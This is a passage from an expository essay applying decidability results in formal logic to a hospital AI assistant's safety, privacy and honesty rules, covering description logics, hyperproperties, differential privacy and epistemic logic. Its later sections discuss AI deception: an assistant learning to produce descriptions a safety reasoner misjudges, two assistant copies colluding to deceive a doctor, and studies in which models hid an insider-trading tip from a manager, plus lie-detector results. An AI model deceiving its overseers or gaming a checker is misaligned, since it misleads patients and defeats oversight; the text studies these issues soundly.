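Other designers kept more of the language and gave up some conclusions. In *A Four-Valued Semantics for Frame-Based Description Languages* (1986), Patel-Schneider changed the meaning of descriptions so that something may belong to a class, not belong, both, or neither. More situations count as possible, so fewer subsumptions hold in all of them, and the remaining ones are easy to compute. Every subsumption that holds is also valid in ordinary logic, but some obvious ones are missing. For example, if all of a person's friends are doctors, and all the friends who are doctors have a speciality, it no longer follows that all the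 friends have a speciality. A friend might both be and not be a doctor, in which case the second statement doesn't require that friend to have a speciality.

CLASSIC, a system developed at AT&T, misses inferences about named individuals. Borgida and Patel-Schneider explain why with the example of a traveller who wants to visit only the Arctic or the Antarctic, and only places with penguins. Someone has forgotten which region is which, but knows that each pole is in one of them, and that there are penguins around the South Pole but none around the North Pole. Since each region either has penguins or lacks them, exactly one has them, and the traveller wants to visit at most one place. To infer this, a program must try each way of matching the poles to the regions, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of individuals.

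CLASSIC does not try them. To describe exactly what it misses, Borgida and Patel-Schneider let each name stand for a set of possible versions of an individual. One version of the Arctic may then have penguins while another has none, so the conclusion about the traveller no longer follows. CLASSIC's algorithm finds every subsumption that holds under this weaker meaning. This partly answers Levesque and Brachman's worry that nobody could specify what an incomplete program computes, though users have to learn an unfamiliar meaning for names.

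Engineers used CLASSIC for years to configure telephone transmission equipment with thousands of parts. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider (1998), in *Usability Issues in Knowledge Representation Systems*, attribute its success partly to practical features such as its ability to explain its conclusions. They also warn that an incomplete reasoner can fail to report a contradiction, so users may need explanations of the conclusions it missed.

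Cyc went furthest in keeping an expressive language. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to encode common-sense knowledge. Its language includes full first-order logic and can quantify over predicates, so no algorithm can find all and only the statements that follow from its knowledge base. Cyc combines many specialised reasoning methods and stops when it reaches a limit on time or effort. It can state nearly everything on Doyle and Patil's list, but users learn little when it fails to find a proof.

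### Lessons for safety rules

The hospital can expect fake primitives in its own specification. Suppose its language cannot define harm, so "harmful" becomes a primitive predicate. A reasoner will then find no conflict between a rule against harmful instructions and a rule that requires 10,000 mg of paracetamol a day, because nothing connects the dose with harm. Even if the assistant described a lethal instruction in full detail, the reasoner would not classify it as harmful, just as NIKL would not recognise a cat. Decidability guarantees that the reasoner draws every conclusion that follows from the rules, but very little about harm follows from these rules. Somebody has to add the connections between particular acts and harm, and two hospitals may add different ones.

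The history also suggests that a rule in a PSpace-complete language may be quick to check despite the language's worst case, so the hospital should try a good reasoner on its actual rules before removing anything from them. But it should not rely on intuition about which languages are decidable. Experts misjudged KL-ONE and KANDOR, and the constructs responsible looked no more dangerous than others that caused no trouble.

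A missed inference matters more in a safety check than in most ontologies. Someone configuring equipment, for example, can notice an odd result and correct it. The hospital's protection depends on what the assistant does when the reasoner finds no proof. If the assistant blocks only instructions the reasoner can prove forbidden, a missed inference lets a forbidden one through, such as a second anti-inflammatory for the patient with the smudged note. If it passes on only instructions the reasoner can prove permitted, a missed inference can only hold back an acceptable instruction. An incomplete reasoner is acceptable in this second design as long as its proofs are sound, although patients may wait for treatment they need. Requiring proof of permission does not help if the rules conflict, because a sound reasoner working from contradictory rules may prove that almost anything is permitted.

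The other difference is that ontology users want the reasoner to succeed. Nobody gains by writing a definition of kidney disease that it can't handle, so hard cases arise only by accident, and Doyle and Patil's argument for tolerating them relies on them being rare. An AI system trained to get its instructions approved might learn to produce the descriptions that the reasoner misjudges, even if nobody intended this, and hard cases could then become common. Refusing whatever the reasoner fails to approve in time, as is done with untrusted code, would still leave the delays.

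Levesque and Brachman's robot is therefore a better guide for a safety check than the average ontology user. Doyle and Patil allow this exception, since they accept that critical applications need their own design criteria.

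## Privacy

The hospital's privacy rule limits who may see a record, but an assistant can obey it and still reveal what the record contains. Suppose visitors ask whether a patient has HIV, and the assistant answers "no" when the patient doesn't and "I can't discuss that" when the patient does. The assistant never shows anyone a record, but a visitor who knows how it behaves can learn the diagnosis from its refusal.

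To prevent this, the hospital could require that replies to visitors not depend on the diagnosis. It cannot require the same of its annual infection statistics, which have to depend on patients' diagnoses. It can only limit how much anyone learns from them about a single patient. Rules about access, dependence on a secret, and statistical leakage need different formal languages, and the decidability results differ too.

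### Access, purpose and later conduct

Access rules are the easiest to formalise. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as a flow of information that suits its context, rather than as secrecy or control over information. A blood test result may go from the laboratory to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) describes a norm as specifying a sender, a recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and a transmission principle, a condition such as consent.

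The original privacy rule mentions only a recipient x and a patient y. We can add a type of information t and a purpose p:

∀x ∀y ∀t ∀p (Sends(x, y, t, p) → (Treats(x, y) ∧ Clinical(t) ∧ Care(p)) ∨ (Bills(x, y) ∧ Invoice(t) ∧ Payment(p)))

A privacy rule might allow the assistant to send clinical information to people treating the patient, for the purpose of care, and invoices to people billing the patient, for the purpose of payment. All the quantifiers in this rule are universal, so it belongs to the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, and a program can decide whether a set of such rules guarantees a stricter legal standard. *The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), a paper on software that stops data leaks, writes norms as Horn rules, each concluding that some disclosure is allowed, and analyses them in the same class.

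The new rule forbids a nurse on the roster from opening a record out of curiosity. But "care" is a primitive predicate, and the assistant's only evidence of a nurse's purpose is usually the nurse's own statement, so a nurse who lies will pass the check.

Norms can also depend on what happened before a disclosure and what must happen after it. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, formalised parts of Nissenbaum's theory in temporal logic to cover such norms. For example, with one instant per day, the hospital could require

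G ∀x ∀y (SendsForResearch(x, y) → Consented(y) ∧ F³⁰ Deletes(x, y))

Suppose a policy lets an assistant send y's data to researcher x only if y has consented, and requires x to delete the data within 30 days. The assistant can check for past consent with a stored flag. It cannot make x delete the data, but it can refuse to create duties that nobody could fulfil. If x's funder requires everyone to keep data for ten years, the two duties conflict, and a satisfiability test can find the conflict before the assistant sends the data. Barth and colleagues show that standard decision procedures for temporal logic can solve several such problems, including working out what an action requires later and comparing a policy with a law.

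According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), Barth and colleagues wrote their norms in first-order temporal logic but could enforce them only in the propositional version. The hospital would then again need a separate formula for each pair of people. Later monitors work directly with restricted first-order fragments, and some keep a compact summary of the log instead of all of it. The workshop report also notes that real privacy norms refer to people's purposes and beliefs. A law might allow a disclosure if a doctor believes that it will prevent an injury, and someone has to tell the program whether the doctor believes this.

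A system must also get its norms from outside the logic because, as *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) points out, they keep changing. For example, if patients come to expect that their pharmacist can see their test results, somebody has to rewrite the rule.

### Replies that must not depend on a secret

Noninterference requires that what an observer sees stay the same when only the secret changes. An assistant that refuses to discuss HIV only when a patient has it violates this requirement. A single run is not enough to show the violation, because "I can't discuss that" is an acceptable reply if every visitor gets it.

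To see that no rule about single runs can express noninterference, compare three assistants:

| | Patient has HIV | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | "I can't discuss that" | "I can't discuss that" |
| Assistant B | "No" | "No" |
| Assistant C | "I can't discuss that" | "No" |

A and B reveal nothing, although B sometimes lies, while C reveals the diagnosis. Each run of C is also a possible run of A or B, so any rule that checks runs one at a time and accepts both A and B must also accept C. Noninterference is therefore a hyperproperty, a rule that compares several runs of a system.

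Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL for such rules. It adds quantifiers over traces to linear temporal logic. Let i stand for what a visitor asks and o for the reply, and write i₁ for the value of i on trace π₁. Noninterference is then

∀π₁ ∀π₂ (G (i₁ ↔ i₂) → G (o₁ ↔ o₂))

If the visitor asks the same questions throughout two runs, the replies are also the same. The diagnosis does not appear in the formula, so it may differ between the runs.

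This version misses some leaks. Suppose two visitors ask the same opening question about different patients and get different replies, and then only one of them asks a follow-up question. The opening replies leaked something, but the formula is still satisfied because the visitors' questions are not the same throughout. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) discusses a stronger version that rules out this leak by requiring the replies to agree until the questions differ.

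Even the stronger version covers only what its author lists as observable. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero. Its output is always the same, but anyone who times it can estimate the number. Similarly, if an assistant takes longer to answer questions about patients with long records, anyone who times it can estimate the length of a patient's record.

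Other replies are supposed to depend on private facts. If patients can choose whether visitors may learn their ward, the reply has to reveal that choice. The hospital can allow this by adding a condition that makes the formula compare only runs in which the patient made the same choice. Clarkson and colleagues treat a password checker the same way, since it must reveal whether a password is correct.

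Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies even if the diagnosis plays no part. Generalised noninterference allows for this. With h for the secret, it is

∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₃ G ((i₁ ↔ i₃) ∧ (o₁ ↔ o₃) ∧ (h₂ ↔ h₃))

For any two runs π₁ and π₂, there must be a third that looks to the visitor like π₁ but has the secret diagnosis of π₂. What the visitor sees is then consistent with every diagnosis that occurs in some run.

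### Checking a system

HyperLTL model checking is decidable for finite-state systems. To check plain noninterference, a program can run two copies of the system side by side and search for two runs with the same questions but different replies. A system with n states has n² pairs of states, so the search takes time polynomial in n. The main obstacle is that an assistant has an enormous number of states.

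Generalised noninterference is harder to check because the program must find a suitable π₃ for every π₁ and π₂. Each further switch between "for all" and "there is" can add another exponential to the running time. *The Keys to Decidable HyperLTL Satisfiability* (Mascle and Zimmermann, 2019) describes the problem as nonelementary, meaning that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time. Practical rules have few switches, and tools have already used such checks to detect software that cheats in emissions tests. Checking is also easier if the system never returns to an earlier state, as when every conversation ends after a fixed number of steps. *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures* (2026) reports that the problem is then PSpace-complete.

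These results require a finite system. Pérez-Acle proved that, for arbitrary programs, no method can confirm every case of confidentiality or every breach of it.

These formulas also compare runs in lockstep. If the assistant takes one extra step to open a long record, its reply comes an instant later, and the formula counts the delay as a difference even if the visitor cannot notice it. More general logics let the runs advance at different speeds, but *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts* (2025) explains that this makes model checking undecidable, even for finite systems. *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2021) identifies decidable fragments that can still express noninterference.

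### Checking whether the rules conflict

A rule whose only trace quantifiers are "for all" is easy to test for consistency, because if a set of traces satisfies it, so does any one of those traces alone. Finkbeiner and Hahn therefore delete the trace variables and test whether the resulting ordinary temporal formula is satisfiable, a PSpace-complete problem. Consistency can mean little, however, since an assistant with only one possible run automatically satisfies noninterference.

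When "there is" comes before "for all", the small-model argument for the Bernays–Schönfinkel class works again. It is enough to try each trace introduced by "there is" in place of every "for all" variable. With n "there is" variables and m "for all" variables, there are nᵐ combinations, and the problem is ExpSpace-complete. The hospital needs this form to compare two versions of noninterference. The first version fails to imply the second exactly when there is a system where all pairs of traces satisfy the first but some pair violates the second.

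Allowing "for all traces there is a trace" makes consistency undecidable, because such formulas can require infinitely many traces. Suppose a specification has three parts:

- Some run has an alarm at the first instant.
- No run has more than one alarm.
- If a run has an alarm at some instant, then some run has one at the next instant.

The specification requires a run with an alarm at instant 1, another with an alarm at instant 2, and so on forever. Such formulas can also encode computations as grids, with one run for each row, as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2025), in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder*, proved that checking consistency is highly undecidable, as it is in PCTL, so no algorithm can confirm every consistent specification or every conflict.

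Generalised noninterference has the dangerous order of quantifiers, but it is much simpler than the worst formulas of that form. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (Beutner, Carral and colleagues, 2022) studies how the difficulty changes with the temporal part of the formula and with the ordinary temporal rules that accompany it. A formula is temporally safe if every violation of its temporal part shows up after finitely many steps.

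| Specification | Is it consistent? |
|---|---|
| Only "for all" or only "there is" | PSpace-complete |
| "There is" before "for all" | ExpSpace-complete |
| "For all" before "there is", any temporal part | Highly undecidable |
| The same order, temporally safe | Undecidable, but an algorithm can confirm every conflict |
| The same order, a single "always" and no "next" | NExpTime-complete |
| The previous case with any ordinary temporal rules added | Highly undecidable |

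Generalised noninterference on its own falls under the NExpTime-complete case. The hospital will want to combine it with rules about what the assistant must do, such as eventually answering every request, and the problem is undecidable for such combinations in general.

Limiting the size of the models restores decidability. Mascle and Zimmermann proved that deciding whether a formula has a model with at most k traces is ExpSpace-complete. This limit is a poor fit for an assistant, because a visitor who can choose between two questions at each of 20 steps can produce over a million different runs. The hospital can instead limit the number of states in the system, but then the running time is again nonelementary.

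*Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, December 2025) presents FOLHyper, a tool for specifications that have no decision procedure. It translates a temporally safe formula into a first-order formula that is satisfiable in exactly the same cases. The translation works because a safety rule only needs each instant to have a next one, which first-order logic can express. An ordinary theorem prover then looks for a contradiction. The tool may report that the formula is satisfiable, unsatisfiable or unknown, or it may run forever.

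Suppose the hospital adopts generalised noninterference for infections but also wants a sign telling visitors whether a patient is infectious. FOLHyper tested rules of this form, in which the output always copies the secret. These rules are consistent if the secret never varies, because then there is nothing to reveal. When the specification also required two different secrets, the tool proved a contradiction in a quarter of a second. Earlier tools could not prove such conflicts for formulas with arbitrary quantifiers. But none of the provers that Beutner and Finkbeiner tried could show that the alarm specification is consistent, because all its models are infinite.

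### How much a reply reveals

Generalised noninterference only requires that every reply be possible with every secret. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that either copies a secret bit, prints 0 or prints 1. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program passes. But if the three actions are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times in three.

Differential privacy limits such statistical leakage. A randomised program A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent inputs u and u′ and every set S of outputs,

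Pr(A(u) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(A(u′) ∈ S) + δ

Two databases are usually defined as adjacent if they differ in one person's data. If δ = 0, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. If ε = 0 as well, the output's distribution cannot depend on anyone's data, so the statistics would be useless.

Randomised response is a simple method that satisfies differential privacy. Suppose the assistant asks patients whether they have used illegal drugs, and tosses a coin before it stores each answer. If the coin lands heads, the assistant stores the true answer. If it lands tails, the assistant tosses again and stores "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A patient who has used drugs gets a stored "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and one who has not gets it with probability 1/4. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same is true for a stored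 "no", so the method is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The hospital can still estimate how many patients have used drugs. If a fraction f have, the expected fraction of stored "yes" answers is 1/4 + f/2, so 350 "yes" answers out of 1,000 give an estimate of f = 0.2. A stored "yes" then raises the probability that a particular patient has used drugs from 20 per cent to only about 43 per cent (0.15 / 0.35). Repeating the question weakens the protection. If the hospital asks ten times, with new coin tosses each time, the ratio can reach 3¹⁰ = 59,049, so the hospital must limit the total leakage and not just the leakage from each answer.

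We can check randomised response with a few comparisons because we have calculated all its probabilities. We may not be able to calculate them for a program that loops. Barthe, Chadha and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* that differential privacy is undecidable for a simple programming language, even when the input and output are single bits and every program stops with probability 1.

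Like the proof for PCTL, theirs starts from a machine M with two whole-number counters. It turns M into a program with a secret bit, which works as follows:

1. It draws a random real number r. If r is not positive, it outputs 0 and stops.
2. It simulates M, storing a counter value n as (n + 1) × r. To add one to a counter it adds r, and to test for zero it compares the stored number with r.
3. It draws another random number to decide when to end the simulation. Every number of steps has a positive probability.
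4. It outputs 1 if M has halted by then and the secret bit is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0.

If M never halts, the program always outputs 0 and reveals nothing. If M halts, the program outputs 1 with positive probability when the secret is 1 and with probability zero when the secret is 0. This violates differential privacy for every ε, because e^ε times zero is zero. The program is therefore differentially private exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can even confirm that every private program is private.

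Barthe and colleagues restore decidability by forbidding programs to assign values to real or integer variables inside loops. The program above breaks this restriction because it updates its counters in a loop. A permitted program can use only a bounded number of random reals and integers, and its output may depend on them only through comparisons, such as whether one is larger than another. This makes the program equivalent to a finite Markov chain, even though its variables can take infinitely many values.

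The chain's probabilities are ratios of polynomials in ε and e^ε, so whether the program is private for every positive ε is a question about real arithmetic with exponentials. Tarski asked whether that theory is decidable, and the question is still open. Here, however, the exponential applies only to the single variable ε, and Scott McCallum and Volker Weispfenning proved that this fragment is decidable. Barthe and colleagues used this result to build a tool that either proves privacy or returns a counterexample. It handles randomised response and several more complicated standard methods.

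The restriction to finitely many inputs and outputs suits a table of yearly statistics with rounded numbers, but not an assistant's free-text replies, which are too numerous to check one by one even with a maximum length. Researchers continue to work on programs outside this class. *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions* (2025) covers Gaussian noise, another common kind, and *SuperDP* (2026) proposes a method for proving that a program is not private.

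### Inference from public facts

Suppose a visitor sees a bottle of pills on a colleague's desk and asks the assistant what the drug treats. The assistant answers from general medical knowledge that doctors prescribe it for HIV. It has not opened any record, so it obeys the access rule. It would have given the same answer whatever the colleague's record contained, so it satisfies noninterference, and the answer is differentially private with respect to the hospital's records. The visitor has still learned something that the colleague may have wanted to keep private.

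AI makes it easier to infer private facts, such as a colleague's diagnosis from the pills they take. In a 2025 lecture, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum lists data aggregation, profiling and prediction among the technologies and practices that threaten privacy. Contextual integrity can at least express the objection, as a norm against helping people infer a colleague's diagnosis. But "helps to infer" would be another primitive predicate, and whether it holds depends on what the person asking already knows and why they are asking, since patients routinely ask the same question about their own pills.

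Decidable logics can therefore express rules about who may receive which records and on what conditions, which make up a large part of the ordinary idea of privacy. A hospital can enforce these rules with a filter, provided that the roster is accurate and people state their purposes honestly. Dependence on a secret and statistical leakage also have exact definitions, but the decision procedures cover finite systems and restricted programs, and an assistant that converses freely is too large for them in practice. There is no such definition of an intrusive inference, so a hospital that wants its assistant to avoid making one will have to rely on something other than a decision procedure.

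## Non-deception

Suppose a patient's scan shows a tumour but his blood tests are normal. He has agreed that his daughter may know his results, and she asks the hospital's assistant how the tests went. "The scan was clear" is false and would mislead her. "His blood tests were normal" is true but might mislead her too. The hospital's honesty rule says the assistant must not lead anyone to believe something it thinks is false, so it forbids either reply if it misleads her. A program that compares each sentence with the facts would catch only the false one.

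### Falsehood, lying and deception

Philosophers still argue about how to define lying and deception, but Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, extracts conditions that most of them accept. A speaker lies if they tell someone something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. It is still a lie if the statement happens to be true or the hearer doesn't believe it. A speaker deceives someone if they intentionally give that person evidence that leads to a belief the speaker considers false. The evidence need not be a statement, but the attempt must succeed.

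Write Bₛ for "the speaker believes", Bₕ for "the hearer believes" and Iₛ for "the speaker intends". A lie that p is then

Says(p) ∧ Bₛ ¬p ∧ Iₛ Bₕ p

Of the formal definitions of lying that Heidenreich compares, only this one, by Sakama and colleagues, meets every condition. Here is how the three ideas apply to the daughter's question:

| What the assistant does | False statement? | Lie? | Deception? |
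|---|---|---|---|
| Says the scan was clear, and she believes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says the scan was clear, and she doesn't believe it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says the blood tests were normal so that she will think he is well, and she does | No | No | Yes |
| Stays silent so that she will think he is well, and she does | No | No | Yes |
| Jokes that he is fitter than his doctors | Yes | No | No |
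| Reports a clear scan because someone misfiled another patient's result | Yes | No | No |

Silence is the most disputed case. If the assistant normally messages the daughter about every abnormal result, for example, its silence is evidence that the results are normal. Some philosophers would call that silence a lie if a result was abnormal, while Heidenreich treats withholding information as a separate kind of dishonesty.

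The hospital's rule doesn't mention intention, so it is slightly wider than a ban on deception. If the daughter takes the joke seriously, the assistant has broken the rule as worded, although it has neither lied nor deceived.

### A lie in a model with two worlds

Logics of knowledge and belief describe what people believe by listing the situations they consider possible. A model contains a set of worlds, the facts that are true in each, and arrows for each person from each world to the worlds they consider possible there. Someone believes p in a world if p is true in every world their arrows lead to from there. In models of knowledge, every world has an arrow to itself for each person, so nobody can know something false. Models of belief drop that requirement, so people can be wrong.

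In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) treats a lie as an action that changes such a model. An announcement of p is truthful if the speaker believes p, a lie if the speaker believes not-p, and a bluff if the speaker believes neither. After any of the three, a trusting hearer stops considering worlds where the speaker doesn't believe p, while the speaker's own arrows stay the same.

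Let p mean that the scan was clear. The assistant has read the scan report and the daughter hasn't.

| | Assistant considers possible | Daughter, before the lie | Daughter, after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: tumour (actual) | World 1 | Worlds 1 and 2 | World 2 |
| World 2: clear scan | World 2 | Worlds 1 and 2 | World 2 |

At first the daughter believes neither p nor not-p. When the assistant tells her that the scan was clear, her arrows to world 1 disappear, because the assistant doesn't believe p there. She now falsely believes p. She also believes that the assistant believes p, since it does in world 2. The assistant still believes not-p, and it believes that she believes the lie.

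If she had already seen the scan, she would have considered only world 1 possible, and the lie would have removed her last arrow. She would then believe every statement, including contradictions. In van Ditmarsch's two repairs, the hearer either ignores a statement that contradicts her beliefs or revises those beliefs to fit it.

The logic leaves out intention, so it cannot distinguish a lie from a joke. It also shows that a monitor has to judge a statement by what is true when it is made. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies lies that become true when told. Suppose the assistant tells the daughter, "Either the scan was clear or you believe it was," when both halves are false. She knows that she doesn't believe the scan was clear, so she concludes that it was. Her new belief makes the second half true, and therefore the whole sentence, so a monitor that checked it after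 the conversation would find nothing wrong.

### Which questions about belief are decidable

*The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French, 2024) reports that satisfiability in the basic logics is NP-complete for one person and PSpace-complete for several, and that checking a formula in a finite model takes linear time. Satisfiability remains decidable when particular lies are added, because van Ditmarsch's rules rewrite any formula about beliefs after an announcement as a formula about beliefs before it. The hospital can therefore check whether rules about a fixed list of statements are consistent.

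Decidability can fail when a rule covers everything the assistant might say. For example, a rule might require that the assistant always have something it can truthfully say in front of a patient and a visitor that lets the patient know his result but not the visitor. This rule quantifies over all announcements, including those about what people know. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French prove that satisfiability is undecidable for three logics of this kind with two or more people. For two of the three, an algorithm can still confirm every inconsistency. Checking a rule against a finite model also remains decidable, since an announcement can only narrow the model to one of finitely many sets of worlds. *Satisfiability of Quantified Boolean Announcements* (2022) shows that satisfiability becomes decidable if the quantifier covers only statements of plain fact, with no mention of what anyone knows.

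The hospital may also ask whether the assistant could use its permitted messages to make a nurse falsely believe that a doctor had approved a dose. This is a planning problem with a starting model, a list of actions and a goal about beliefs. No algorithm solves all such problems, because plans can be any length and the model can grow with every action. It grows, for example, when people are unsure which message someone sent, because each possible world then splits into several.

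*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) shows that the problem stays undecidable even if no action changes any fact and the conditions for acting mention beliefs about facts but not beliefs about beliefs. The proof uses a puzzle by Emil Post, in which each block has one string of digits on top and another below. The puzzle asks whether some row of blocks, with repeats allowed, reads the same along the top and the bottom. With the blocks 0/01 and 11/1 the answer is yes, because both lines read 011. No algorithm can solve every such puzzle. Achilleos represents the two lines as two chains of worlds. Some actions add a block to both chains, and later ones remove matching digits from the ends. The goal is reachable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

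Planning becomes decidable when only plain facts determine whether an action is possible. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that the problem is then PSpace-complete if no action changes the facts, and NP-complete for some simple kinds of action, such as public and private announcements. A message the assistant sends only to nurses who don't yet know a result falls outside this class.

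Strategies cause a worse problem, because even checking a finite model becomes undecidable. Suppose two copies of the assistant see different parts of the hospital's records, remember everything they have seen, and might cooperate to keep a doctor deceived forever. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a team has a strategy that achieves this whatever the other players do. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Țiplea, 2011) constructs, for any program, a finite game in which two players can stay safe forever against a third exactly when the program never stops. A player must act the same way after any two histories that look the same to that player. The proof encodes the program's memory cells in different histories and uses this constraint to make neighbouring cells agree.

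Decidability can be restored here by restricting either the games or the strategies. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) restores it for games with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Strategies can instead be limited to short lists of if-then rules. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose such lists and a conventional checker to certify them, and gets the right outcome in 92 per cent of its tests. This is a good way to show that the two copies could deceive the doctor, because the checker certifies the strategy. If the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist, and only a search through all the lists up to the limit would rule it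 out.

### Deception in causal games

None of these logics of belief tests whether the speaker meant to mislead. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception that defines both belief and intention in terms of behaviour. It applies to structural causal games, which are structural causal models where some variables are players' decisions and others are their payoffs. A setting fixes all the chance variables, so a setting and the players' policies together determine the value of every variable.

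- A player *believes* p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently on observing that p is false.
- A player *intends* an outcome if the outcome is its reason for preferring its policy to some alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the player would be content with the alternative.
- S *deceives* T about p if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes p, and S does not believe p.

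This definition doesn't require a false statement, so it covers misleading truths and deliberate silence. An honest mistake isn't deception because it fails the last condition. A joke isn't deception either, unless the speaker tells it to influence what the hearer does.

In their first game, a signaller S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, and chooses to defend or retreat. Another player, T, sees this choice but not S's strength, and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. T's policy is to attack if and only if S retreats. A weak S therefore gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it always defends.

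A weak S that defends deceives T about being strong, because it meets all three conditions. First, T falsely believes that S is strong, since it leaves S alone, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. Second, S intends T to hold back, since S would rather retreat and get 3 points if T were certain not to attack. Third, S doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it had observed. Oddly, the same reasoning implies that S doesn't believe it is weak either, even though it has observed this. The definition must therefore require only that S *not believe* the false statement, because a definition that required S to believe the opposite would not count this case as deception.

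The checking procedure takes a game, the players' policies, an alternative policy for S and a statement p. For every setting, it works out whether S intends to cause T's decision, whether each player believes p, and whether p is true. It reports deception if any setting meets all the conditions.

In the second game, S sees a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2, and reports a number to T, who bets on X. S usually gains when T is right, but in one case out of ten, S gains more if T bets on the next number up (counting 0 as next after 2). S can profit from a false report in those cases, and T's best strategy is still to trust S.

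Sahbane and colleagues trained S in three ways. The first had no safeguard. The second, path-specific objectives, removed S's influence on T during training so that S could not learn to exploit it. The third, shielding, started from a policy known to be honest and accepted a better one only if it passed the deception check.

| Training | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest payoff | Deceptive, highest payoff |
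| Path-specific objectives | Honest, best honest payoff | Not deceptive, but S learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, best honest payoff | Honest, best honest payoff |

Removing S's influence fails in the second game because S can earn points there only by influencing T. An assistant trained that way would have no reason to inform anyone.

The check always finishes because the first game has only two settings and the second has six, and within each setting the tests for belief and intention compare only a few actions and payoffs. The check doesn't have to search through possible minds or announcements. However, the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling settings in larger games, but a sample can miss rare settings, and in both of their games S benefits from deceiving only in rare ones. They also assume that each player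 moves once and that T's policy never changes.

### Whether a language model believes or intends anything

In the two games, the designers wrote down what each player observes and wants. Nobody can write this down for a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is hard, and perhaps sometimes impossible in principle, to say what current models believe and intend. They give three reasons:

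- A model may mislead by reflex. If developers train it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- It may be playing a part. Asked to play a secret agent who hides a security breach from the President, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction.
- A prompt may change its beliefs. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its false answers about its identity may have been sincere.

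One reply is to run the experiment that the causal definition calls for, and test whether the model acts differently when the hearer already knows the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports such a test on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had used an illegal tip, and its manager asked whether it had received inside information. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. This is good evidence that the hearer's ignorance affects what these models say.

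The size of the effect depended heavily on the wording, though. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. Checks that use different phrasings could therefore easily give different results. Random sampling can also produce a false answer even when the model assigns the true one a higher probability. When the sampling method left the false answer possible, about one in five answers was false.

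Shkolnikov also objects that the wish to deceive may have come from the prompt or the training data, so the experiments don't show that it belongs to the model. Where the wish came from matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for the honesty rule, because the daughter is misled either way and the causal definition doesn't depend on the source of a player's goals.

We can measure a model's beliefs reasonably well, at least when it has no reason to hide them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that, for the most capable models, a single hidden belief state is enough to reconstruct behaviour across 16 different prompts with high accuracy. The probabilities that the models state are also fairly good measures of that belief state. But a model that is maintaining a lie may also lie about its beliefs.

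Testing lie detectors requires models that demonstrably believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide some behaviour. They found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them, so they trained their own. Their best detector asks the model whether it has just lied and reads its answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists the detector's median score on seven of these models as 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector may be useful for deciding which conversations a person should review, but it is far too unreliable to serve as the belief test in a proof.

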